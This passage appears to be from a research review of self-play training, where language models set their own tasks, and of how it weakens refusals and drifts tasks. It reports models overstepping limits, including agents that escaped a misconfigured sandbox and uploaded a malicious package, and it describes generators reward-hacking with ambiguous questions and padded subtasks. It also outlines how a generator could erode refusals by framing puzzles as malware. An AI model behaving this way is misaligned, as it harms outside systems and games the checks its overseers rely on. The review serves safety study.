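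| Code, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell, by 2.7 to 11.6 points on the three general tests. The drops were far larger on the malware test, where the smaller code model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one, and the larger went from 52 to eight. Some of the other drops are small enough to be chance, since 2.7 points on HEx-PHI is only about eight requests. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, even though each row comes from a single training run.

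Shao and colleagues themselves also trained two of the 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually.

They found a similar decline in AgentGen, in which a language model invents environments and planning tasks, and an agent then trains on worked attempts at those tasks. The agent started as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which does have assistant training. After AgentGen training, it behaved safely in a smaller share of 2,000 test cases involving tools than before. The paper's table of exact figures covers only the *Absolute Zero* models. AgentGen is also a looser example of self-set tasks, because it writes the tasks first and trains the agent afterwards.

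In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, the closest replication, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) applied the *Absolute Zero* method to three small models with assistant training, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They also tried EVOL-RL, which they describe as training on self-generated mathematics problems. Before this training, the models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests. After 500 steps they refused about 70% to 75%, and most of the fall came in the first 200 steps. The loss of refusals therefore isn't limited to Qwen2.5 or to models without assistant training.

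### Willingness and ability

A lower safety score can mean that a model has become more willing to do harm or just better at it. On HEx-PHI, a response that contains prohibited material but does not fulfil the request scores 4 and counts as safe. A model that learns to follow instructions more completely could turn some of those 4s into 5s, which count as unsafe, without becoming more willing to do harm.

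SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, trains on a curriculum that another model adjusts to its current abilities. Shao and colleagues found that its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. But its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor also rose, from 13.0% to 40.5%, and an agent that finishes more tasks will finish more harmful ones. The researchers therefore also had a judging model rate the agent's intentions, which became less safe in most categories. In one case, the original agent refused to edit a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but the trained agent went ahead.

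The malware test is better evidence of willingness, because even useless code counts as a failure to refuse. However, it may partly measure a habit of always answering. The *Absolute Zero* models practised only tasks about code, and they scored −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for anything in the wrong format. A refusal would usually have scored −1. The models would have had little reason to refuse harmless puzzles, but the training still favoured always giving an answer in the expected format. A model with that habit might write code for any request that looks like a programming task, without having become more willing to cause harm in general.

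### Whether human-written tasks have the same effect

Neither Shao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compare self-set tasks with human-written ones under otherwise identical training. Their results show that the whole procedure weakens refusals, but the procedure includes many steps of reinforcement learning on a narrow subject, which could weaken refusals no matter who wrote the tasks.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a control. It used 1,418 harmful prompts to test models trained by reinforcement learning on human-written mathematics and coding problems. One of these models started from Qwen2.5-7B, as did one of the *Absolute Zero* models. Overall, Cho and colleagues found that the training maintained or improved safety, which suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable problems does not have to weaken refusals.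 But the two studies used different harmful prompts, most of the human-written problems were mathematical, and the training methods differed in a way that matters for the explanation Cho and colleagues give.

Their theory assumes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, let r be one way of approaching the answer, g(r) its chance of success and s(r) its chance of being safe. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each approach by

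w(r) = exp(g(r)/β),

then rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β means a stronger penalty. It follows that average safety changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where the covariance and the average both use the starting probabilities. If success and safety are unrelated, the change is zero. Now suppose there are two equally likely approaches: a careful one that is always safe but succeeds half the time, and a reckless one that is never safe but always succeeds. With β = 2, training lowers the share of safe answers from 50% to 44%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.5, it falls to 27%.

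*Absolute Zero* has no such penalty, so the formula does not limit how far training can move its models. The theory also treats each prompt separately. It predicts no change in how a model responds to a harmful request that never appears in training, because that request produces no reward. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on code can change its replies to requests it never trained on. The safety tests consist of such requests, so this effect is the most likely cause of the losses, and the theory leaves it out.

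Shao and colleagues found evidence that the loss of safety after self-play is a general side effect of training. They collected the problems that a 7-billion-parameter code model had solved correctly during self-play and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the solutions, with no reward and no generator adapting to the solver. The share of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. The loss therefore does not require a live loop between generator and solver. Shao and colleagues connect it to an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, apparently because safety training changes a model only superficially.

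The same paper reports a large drop in refusals without any further training or self-set tasks. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on 50 existing software problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of malware requests, down from 99.4%. The notes may not account for the whole drop, because the new prompt also told the agent to use them to complete the current task. In *SEABench* (2026), a stress test for agents that adapt without changing their weights, 32% of attempts by the adapted agents included a safety failure, compared with 24% for the original agents.

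These results make it more likely that self-set tasks weaken refusals mainly for the same reasons as other narrow practice, but they do not rule out an additional effect. To measure one, researchers could train copies of one model with the same method and number of steps, some on self-set coding tasks and others on human-written ones. Another copy could practise on tasks saved from a different copy's self-play, which would show whether it matters that the tasks adapt to the learner.

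### Attempts to preserve refusals

Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the general-purpose models by training it further on 1,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. The model's HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, regaining most of the 4.5 points it had lost.

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of refusals during self-play. They used 1,429 harmful prompts to identify the internal features that contribute most to refusals in the original model, which were fewer than 2% of those they examined. During self-play, they penalised changes in how strongly those features respond. They report that this preserved refusals better than rewarding safe answers did, with little loss of ability. They tested the model on harmful requests that they had not used to find the features.

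Both remedies add safety data from outside the loop without changing the generator. Self-play could also make a model less safe if the generator started producing more tasks that work against refusals, and neither remedy would necessarily help with that.

### Tasks that are hard because the solver is reluctant

If a generator is rewarded more when the solver fails, the reason for the failure does not affect the reward. Most failures come from a lack of skill, but a solver might also fail because it refuses the task. The generator could then earn reward by presenting an easy puzzle as something objectionable, such as part of a computer virus. If the solver occasionally complied, training would make compliance more common, and the solver might learn to set aside its objections in general, not just for puzzles.

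The *Absolute Zero* score could reward such a task. Suppose a solver can always work out a program's output, but refuses three times in four when the comments describe the program as malware. Its solve rate is 0.25, and the generator's expected reward is 0.65, close to the maximum. The guessing task earns the same reward, but here the solver could improve quickly by no longer refusing, so even a score based on measured improvement might favour the task. Once the solver stopped refusing, the task would earn nothing, and the generator would be rewarded for finding wording that the solver still sometimes refused.

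Firm refusals would partly protect against this. If the solver refused 99% of the time, all eight attempts would usually fail, and the expected reward would be only about 0.07. Mild reluctance is therefore easier to exploit. When the two roles share weights, the model may be as reluctant to write such a task as to solve it.

*Absolute Zero* allows this kind of wording. Its filter does not check the meaning of comments, names or text inside a program, and it does not restrict the messages that accompany induction tasks.

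The published tasks show no sign that the generator used this freedom. They are exercises such as rearranging a matrix, replacing numbers according to a table, and finding pairs with a given product. These few examples were chosen for illustration, so they are weak evidence about rare tasks. Shao and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They examined the problems and solutions from self-play with the 7-billion-parameter code model and found ordinary coding tasks with no explicitly harmful content. The model had still lost nearly all its refusals of malware requests, so reluctance probably did not cause that loss.

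The absence of such tasks may also reflect the choice of model. The code model initially refused fewer than a third of malware requests, so the generator had fewer refusals to exploit. The models that Liu and colleagues trained started with a much stronger tendency to refuse, so the tasks generated for them would be a better place to look. Researchers could also record what share of failed attempts in each batch were refusals. If that share rose while the tasks required no more skill, the generator would be exploiting the model's tendency to refuse.

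### What emergent misalignment adds

The last step of the reluctance argument, from bad tasks to bad behaviour in general, has experimental support. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Training on insecure code did not have this effect when the requests explained that the code was for a computer security class. The code's apparent purpose, as well as the code itself, seems to have affected what the models learned.

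Ordinary *Absolute Zero* tasks are an unlikely cause of emergent misalignment. The prompts forbid programs that read files or use a network, which excludes many common security flaws, and a puzzle about sorting numbers does not suggest a harmful purpose. If the generator added malicious language to its puzzles, the training would be closer to the original experiment on emergent misalignment.

Systems that reward a model for putting bugs into working software raise a more immediate question, because the generator's job is to write defective code. If the prompt presents the bugs as practice for a repairer, the result might resemble the security-class version of the experiment. The risk could be greater if long training weakened the connection between the bugs and that purpose, or if the solver shared the generator's weights. These are predictions from the experiments on insecure code, which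 did not involve a generator and solver training each other.

The safety tests of *Absolute Zero* models would be a poor way to detect such a change, because they measure responses to harmful requests. Emergent misalignment also appears in answers to harmless questions, so researchers would need to ask those before and after training. Finding out what goal a model has learned would take another kind of test, like the mazes that separated the cheese from the corner.

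Screening generated tasks for harmful content would help only if the screen recognised the harm. In a stress test reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told a model to write harmful training data and optimised it until it got past a safety screen. This shows that harmful data can pass a screen, but not that a generator would drift towards producing such data without being told to. Testing the solver at regular intervals, as Shao and colleagues did every ten steps, could reveal a change in its behaviour even when every task looked harmless.

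## Generators that use live tools, and the risk to real systems

A task can do harm during training if the agents attempting it have tools that act on real systems. An agent with access to email or a bank account could send messages or move money. The main experiments with tool-using generators avoid this risk because their tools are stored documents, simulated apps or text descriptions. These experiments provide evidence about how such tasks drift, but not about how often drift would damage real systems.

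### What each generator can use

Several of these systems write questions that the solver has to answer by searching. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator a document and the number of "hops", or facts, that a question should link. A three-hop question might start from a castle in the document and ask where its architect was born, which takes two searches. The generator looks up the linking facts, then writes the question and its answer. The solver makes five attempts, and a program marks an attempt correct only if it matches the generator's answer exactly. The prompt describes the tool as a web search, but the tool actually searches a stored copy of English Wikipedia.

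*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts with 50,000 answers from existing question sets. To write a question for each answer, the generator searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for facts that lead to it. A question enters training only if a model can answer it from the documents the generator found, without searching. The solver then makes five attempts with the search tool but without those documents. A judging model marks the answers, and the generator's reward is the share marked wrong.

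*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stored collection of about 15 million documents. Its agents can search the collection, open a document and find a phrase in it, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. Both roles use the same weights, and a frozen copy of the original model checks the questions and answers.

The tools in *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) exist only as text. The generator writes a user's request, a menu of available tools and the correct call, such as a flight booking with particular dates. A program compares the solver's call with the generator's, and the reward depends only on whether the names and values match. No tool runs, although the paper's abstract mentions "real-world tool calls". Acikgoz and colleagues also describe an earlier system, Agent0 (2025), whose agents use Python tools to solve mathematics problems. In a system like that,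 a task's effects depend on what the computer running the code can reach.

The generator in *Explorer-Zero* has the most freedom to act. It works in a simulated household, a simulated science lab and AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps that includes a to-do list, a music service and a payment service. It explores, announces a task and then carries it out, much as Alice does. A program saves the resulting state, resets the world and later compares the solver's result with the saved state.

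| System | What the generator uses | How success is checked | Main problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Zero* | Search over stored Wikipedia pages | Exact match with the generator's answer | Little or no gain after two or three rounds |
| *Search Self-play* | Search over stored Wikipedia pages | A judging model and a preset answer | Ambiguous questions that pass the check |
| *SearchMaster* | Search and reading tools for stored documents | A frozen copy of the original model | Questions that need fewer searches, and needless reopening of documents |
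| *Tool-R0* | Tool descriptions that it writes itself | Comparison with the generator's own call | Repetitive tasks when the prompt is too general |
| *Explorer-Zero* | Simulated worlds and apps | Comparison with a saved state | Fewer tasks that span several apps |

### Search questions become shallow

Tan and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of drift in search tasks. In their basic version, the generator's reward was highest when the solver succeeded half the time. For each task, they tracked the fewest searches used in any successful attempt. This number rose early in training, then settled at two or three as the solver improved. A solver can succeed half the time on a question that takes very little searching, so the reward did not push the generator to keep writing questions that required many searches.

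Their remedy is to reward the generator according to the number of searches. For a task that some but not all of the attempts solve, the reward is

0.2 + 0.8 × min(h/10, 1),

where h is the fewest different searches in any successful attempt. If three attempts succeed with 12, 9 and 3 searches, then h is 3 and the reward is 0.44. Using the lowest number prevents a task with an easy shortcut from scoring well just because some attempts missed the shortcut. With this reward, h stayed between 8 and 10.

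A high h could also mean that the solver had learned to search more than it needed to, so h alone does not prove that the questions were deep. Scores on an outside test provide better support. The original 9-billion-parameter model answered 30.1% of the test's questions. Basic self-play raised this to 45.2%, and adding the new reward raised it to 52.9%. The full method, with two further changes, reached 60.2%. Basic self-play therefore produced half of the total gain, even though its questions had become shallow.

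Another change addresses drift in how the agents use their tools. Opening documents often led to correct answers early in training, so training reinforced it. Both roles then opened more and more documents per search. Tan and colleagues found that, in late attempts with at least twice as many openings as searches, 56% of the extra openings were of documents the agent had already seen. They added a penalty that starts at 1.5 openings per search and reaches its maximum of 0.5 points at 2.5. The penalty kept the ratio low and raised the test score by 2.5 points.

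Reopening a stored document is harmless, but the same process could reinforce a needless action with side effects, such as submitting a form again to make sure it went through. The answer check would not penalize this, since the final answer would still be correct.

Some search questions seem to require more searching than they do. Tan and colleagues had the original model write 10,000 questions meant to require several documents, but a judging model classified only 24% as doing so. Another 47% needed just one lookup, and the rest leaked their answers or lacked support. When the generator had to build an explicit chain of facts before writing a question, the share of real multi-document questions rose to 46%. Training with the full method raised it to 79%. The weakness was present before any training, so it is not an example of drift. The comparison also leaves out a generator trained by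 basic self-play, which would have shown whether self-play makes the problem worse.

In *Dr. Zero*, Yue and colleagues gave R-Zero and a similar method a search tool, and more than 93% of the questions they sampled from each were one-hop. To counter this, Dr. Zero requests a fixed mix in which 60% of questions should have two to four hops. The actual share may be lower, because a question written to a four-hop prompt may still have a shortcut.

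Dr. Zero's 7-billion-parameter solver also stopped improving early. Its average on outside tests was 0.366 after one round, 0.372 after two and 0.360 after three. The 3-billion-parameter solver was still improving slowly in the third round. The paper attributes the most common training failures to inconsistencies in how the software converted text to tokens between turns, so the dip is not good evidence that the questions drifted.

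### Ambiguous questions that pass the check

Lu and colleagues added their document check because a generator rewarded for the solver's failures could write questions with wrong answers. The generator still got past the check with an ambiguous question. Given the answer "Otis Williams", it searched for the name, found that he sang with the Temptations, and wrote the question "Temptations singer". The documents from that search featured Williams, so a model reading them would give the expected answer. But the group has had many singers, and in one printed attempt the solver searched more widely, answered "David Ruffin" and was marked wrong. In another attempt, it happened to choose Williams.

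The model has different information during the check than when it solves the task, so the generator gains from questions that are clear in its own documents but ambiguous elsewhere. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing four unrelated documents into the check. This raised average scores from 58.5 to 60.0 on general questions and from 38.2 to 41.6 on multi-step ones. Without the check, the scores were 49.5 and 36.7.

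Unrelated documents should often expose the ambiguity in a question like "Who is the earliest-born individual?", because one of them may mention someone born earlier. They are less likely to expose it in "Temptations singer", since four random documents will rarely mention another member of the group. A stronger check would search for other correct answers.

The exact-match rule in *Dr. Zero* creates a similar incentive. If the generator's answer is "United Kingdom" and the solver sometimes writes "Britain", those correct attempts are marked wrong. The question can then look usefully difficult even though only the wording of the answers varies. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce but do not eliminate incorrect and ambiguous answers, and they leave protection against reward hacking to future work.

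Penalizing invalid questions can reduce the share of valid ones. In the standard version of *Search Self-play*, a question that fails the filter earns a reward of zero, and the share of valid questions rose from almost none to about half. When Lu and colleagues changed the zero to −0.1, the share fell towards zero instead. A negative reward makes the question just written less likely but gives the generator no information about what to write instead. The generator's output became more random and therefore more likely to be invalid, which led to more penalties.

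Meanwhile, the solver's reward kept rising. Few new questions were arriving, so the solver trained on stored ones until it overfitted to them. Anyone watching only its reward would have thought training was going well.

### Imaginary tools and simulated accounts

Acikgoz and colleagues found that a generator asked only in general terms for varied tasks kept producing the same few kinds. They therefore specify each task's subject, type of conversation, number of available tools and number of correct calls, so the variety comes partly from a list that people wrote.

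A less visible influence on the tasks is a small reward when every value in the correct call appears in the request. This discourages the generator from inventing details. It also favours requests like "book a table for 4 on 2026-12-12" over "book a table for my family next Saturday", where the solver has to work out the values. People often speak in the second way, so the reward could push the tasks away from ordinary use. The paper does not measure whether this happened.

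It does report rare reward hacking, in which tasks passed the automatic checks but were poor practice, and says this became less common with stronger models. It gives no rate, so the effect on training is unclear. Training the generator still helped overall. The 1.5-billion-parameter solver averaged 47.8% on outside tests, compared with 41.7% when the generator was never trained and 24.9% before self-play. When the generator and solver shared weights, the average was only 30.4%. SearchMaster does well with shared weights, so sharing them is not always this harmful.

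*Explorer-Zero* has the most detailed record of how tool tasks change. Between the first and last ten training steps analysed, the share of AppWorld tasks that involved more than one app fell from 27% to 18%, and the average number of different app functions used per task fell from 5.9 to 5.2. But the steps within a task became more connected. The number of task segments that depended on information from an earlier step rose from 0.57 to 1.13 per task.

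The generator was narrowing its range despite a bonus of 0.3 for each different app it used. The bonus counts apps the generator visits even if the finished task doesn't need them, which may be one reason it didn't prevent the narrowing. A second bonus of 0.3, for each subtask the generator declares, doesn't appear to have caused the narrowing, because a generator trained without it narrowed faster.

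The subtask bonus left room for padding. In one printed example from late in training, the generator declared three subtasks while making a playlist. The first was logging in, which the prompt had told it not to count, but the filter let it through. Three subtasks earn a bonus of 0.9, almost as much as the maximum of 1 for ideal difficulty. One example cannot show how common padding was, but in the paper's broader analysis, the bonus made more of the generator's actions relevant to the final task, which suggests that padding did not dominate.

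The solver still learned despite the narrowing. The 30-billion-parameter solver completed 59.7% of AppWorld's test tasks, up from 25.2% before training. A solver trained on human-written tasks completed 62.7%, and one trained first through self-play and then on human-written tasks completed 69.2%.

The success check has a more serious limitation for any system that might later use real accounts. It compares changes only in apps that the generator changed and that the task mentions. If the task is to create a playlist, a solver that created the right playlist and also sent someone money would pass, because the check does not cover the payment app. According to the paper's ethics statement, these checks measure completion, not whether an action is safe or appropriate.

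The method also depends on being able to undo every action. The generator carries out a task once, then the solver makes 16 attempts during training, each from the same starting state. If the task were to pay a friend from a real account, the friend could receive 17 payments.

### What could draw tasks toward real systems

A generator could come to favour tasks that involve real systems if those tasks earned it more reward. They might earn more because live services are unreliable, which can make the tasks look moderately difficult.

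The reward in *Dr. Zero* shows how this might work. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, it is the *Absolute Zero* score with five attempts instead of eight, multiplied by 5/4. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

(5/4) × [(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁵].

This is largest, at about 0.67, when p is roughly one third. Suppose the solver could use the live web, and a question depended on a website that randomly blocks two attempts in three. The question would receive almost exactly the maximum reward. Like the guessing task, it would keep receiving a high reward however long the solver trained.

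No experiment has measured this effect. A generator would first have to produce such questions by chance, and designers could remove many of them by recording errors separately from wrong answers. But the existing experiments use a stored copy of Wikipedia, which returns the same pages every time, so they would not reveal the problem.

Designers are a more immediate source of pressure toward live tools than drift is, because they can connect a loop to the outside world themselves. They have good reasons to want outside material. Removing the starting document from *Dr. Zero* lowered the 3-billion-parameter solver's average score from 0.304 to 0.245 after one round. SPICE and R-Few use documents and human examples for similar reasons. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest bringing in a stronger model when progress stalls, and Tan and colleagues propose moving from stored documents to "more diverse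 and dynamic web environments".

SearchMaster's results weaken the case for training on the live web soon, since agents can evidently learn a good deal about searching the web without practising on it. SearchMaster trained entirely on stored documents, yet both sizes of model improved on all five tests that used the live web. The average score across those five tests and the offline test rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller model and from 51.3% to 62.5% for the larger one.

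Large companies are already studying these loops. Dr. Zero comes from Meta, Search Self-play from Alibaba, SearchMaster from JD and Explorer-Zero from Qualcomm. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 uses Gemini to propose tasks in games. The four tool-using experiments trained models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of what the largest models would do with the same freedom.

A task's possible effects on real systems depend on what its format can express and what the surrounding computer system allows. A search task can only lead the solver to send queries and read pages, even on the live web. This could overload a website or reveal private text in a query, but it could not delete anyone's files. In Tool-R0, the generator could invent a tool that wipes a disk, and the solver could call it without any effect. But a solver that learned to call such tools might do damage if someone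 later connected it to real ones.

AppWorld tasks can already include payments and messages, but these take place only in simulated apps. If someone replaced those apps with live ones, the same generator could cause real transactions while writing the same kinds of task. Almost all of the protection in such a system comes from the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which the agents act.

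### When the sandbox fails

Sandboxes sometimes fail to keep models away from real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems outside the test environment during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

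These incidents are not examples of curriculum drift. They happened during tests of the models' abilities, not in a training loop where a generator learned from a solver's results, and the outside systems were exposed by a faulty connection rather than a change in the tasks. There appears to be no public record of a self-generated training task causing harm outside training, but this is only mildly reassuring because the published experiments have given generators so few opportunities to cause it.

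The incidents still matter for self-play because they show that a model's own judgement about whether its surroundings are real is a poor safeguard. Self-play could make that judgement worse, because an agent may practise thousands of tasks in worlds that reset after every attempt, where recklessness is not penalised as long as the check passes. The inaccurate description of Dr. Zero's search tool is harmless, but it is another case in which an agent cannot rely on its instructions to know what is real.

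A learning generator could also make a faulty sandbox more dangerous. With a fixed set of tests, real systems are exposed only to what those tests lead a model to do. A generator that could also reach those systems might learn that tasks involving them have a success rate that earns it reward, and then write more such tasks. Attempts on those systems would increase until someone noticed or the solver mastered the tasks. This is a prediction from how the rewards work, but it is still a reason to place the block on outside connections beyond the training system, where neither the generator nor the solver can change the settings.

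### Whether open-ended learning can be made safe

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman describe a tension between control and creativity in open-ended systems in general. People value such a system because it can produce things they would not have thought of. For the same reason, they cannot list every harmful thing it might produce, and rules strict enough to exclude all surprises would also exclude the useful ones.

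The experiments with tools complicate this argument, because some forms of control increased variety. Tool-R0's generator repeated itself until people specified subjects and numbers of tools. The search generators that Yue and colleagues adapted wrote almost only one-hop questions when nobody asked for more hops. At least in current systems, a generator is often less creative without constraints than with them.

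However, these constraints specify what a task should look like. A rule about what the solver may do to the world is harder to write, since the same action, such as deleting a file, can be the goal of one task and harmful in another. The tension that Ecoffet and colleagues describe may therefore be mild for puzzles and search questions but much stronger for agents that act on live accounts.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that the risks are manageable and that AI needs open-ended learning to surpass people in every area. A system can learn only so much from a fixed collection of human work. To go further, it has to produce new problems and learn from its attempts to solve them.

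Lu and colleagues provide some small-scale support. When they froze the generator, it eventually ran out of useful questions. The solver soon got about 90% of the generator's questions right, and its scores on two outside tests rose and then fell. Its final average over seven tests was 44.2, compared with 49.5 when both roles trained.

But this shows only that new tasks are valuable, which doesn't mean a generator should adapt without limit. DARC's generator stopped training before its solver started, and the solver still did well. Explorer-Zero did best when it trained on human-written tasks after self-play. These models are also far from superhuman, so their results can't show what would be necessary at that level.

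The claim that the risks are manageable depends partly on whether people can follow what the system produces. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. If that observer is a person, a system that stays open-ended also stays somewhat understandable to people. In self-play, though, the reward usually measures what the solver can learn. The long "or" theorems scored well when judged by the solver's success rate, and nobody knew they had come to dominate the tasks until researchers read them. The definition therefore helps only if someone keeps checking that people can still understand the tasks.

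Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. They emphasise that open-ended systems are hard to predict, and argue that safety work should come before deployment. A test examines a system only as it is that day, and a system that keeps setting itself tasks and learning from them will change after it passes.

One response is to stop training, test the model and release only the tested version. In the tool-using experiments, researchers already evaluate saved models whose weights no longer change.

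That reply works only if the training itself is harmless. An agent that practises on live accounts affects other people from its first attempt, when it is least skilled and nobody has tested it. Training such an agent is already a form of deployment, so the safety checks would have to come before its first self-set task.
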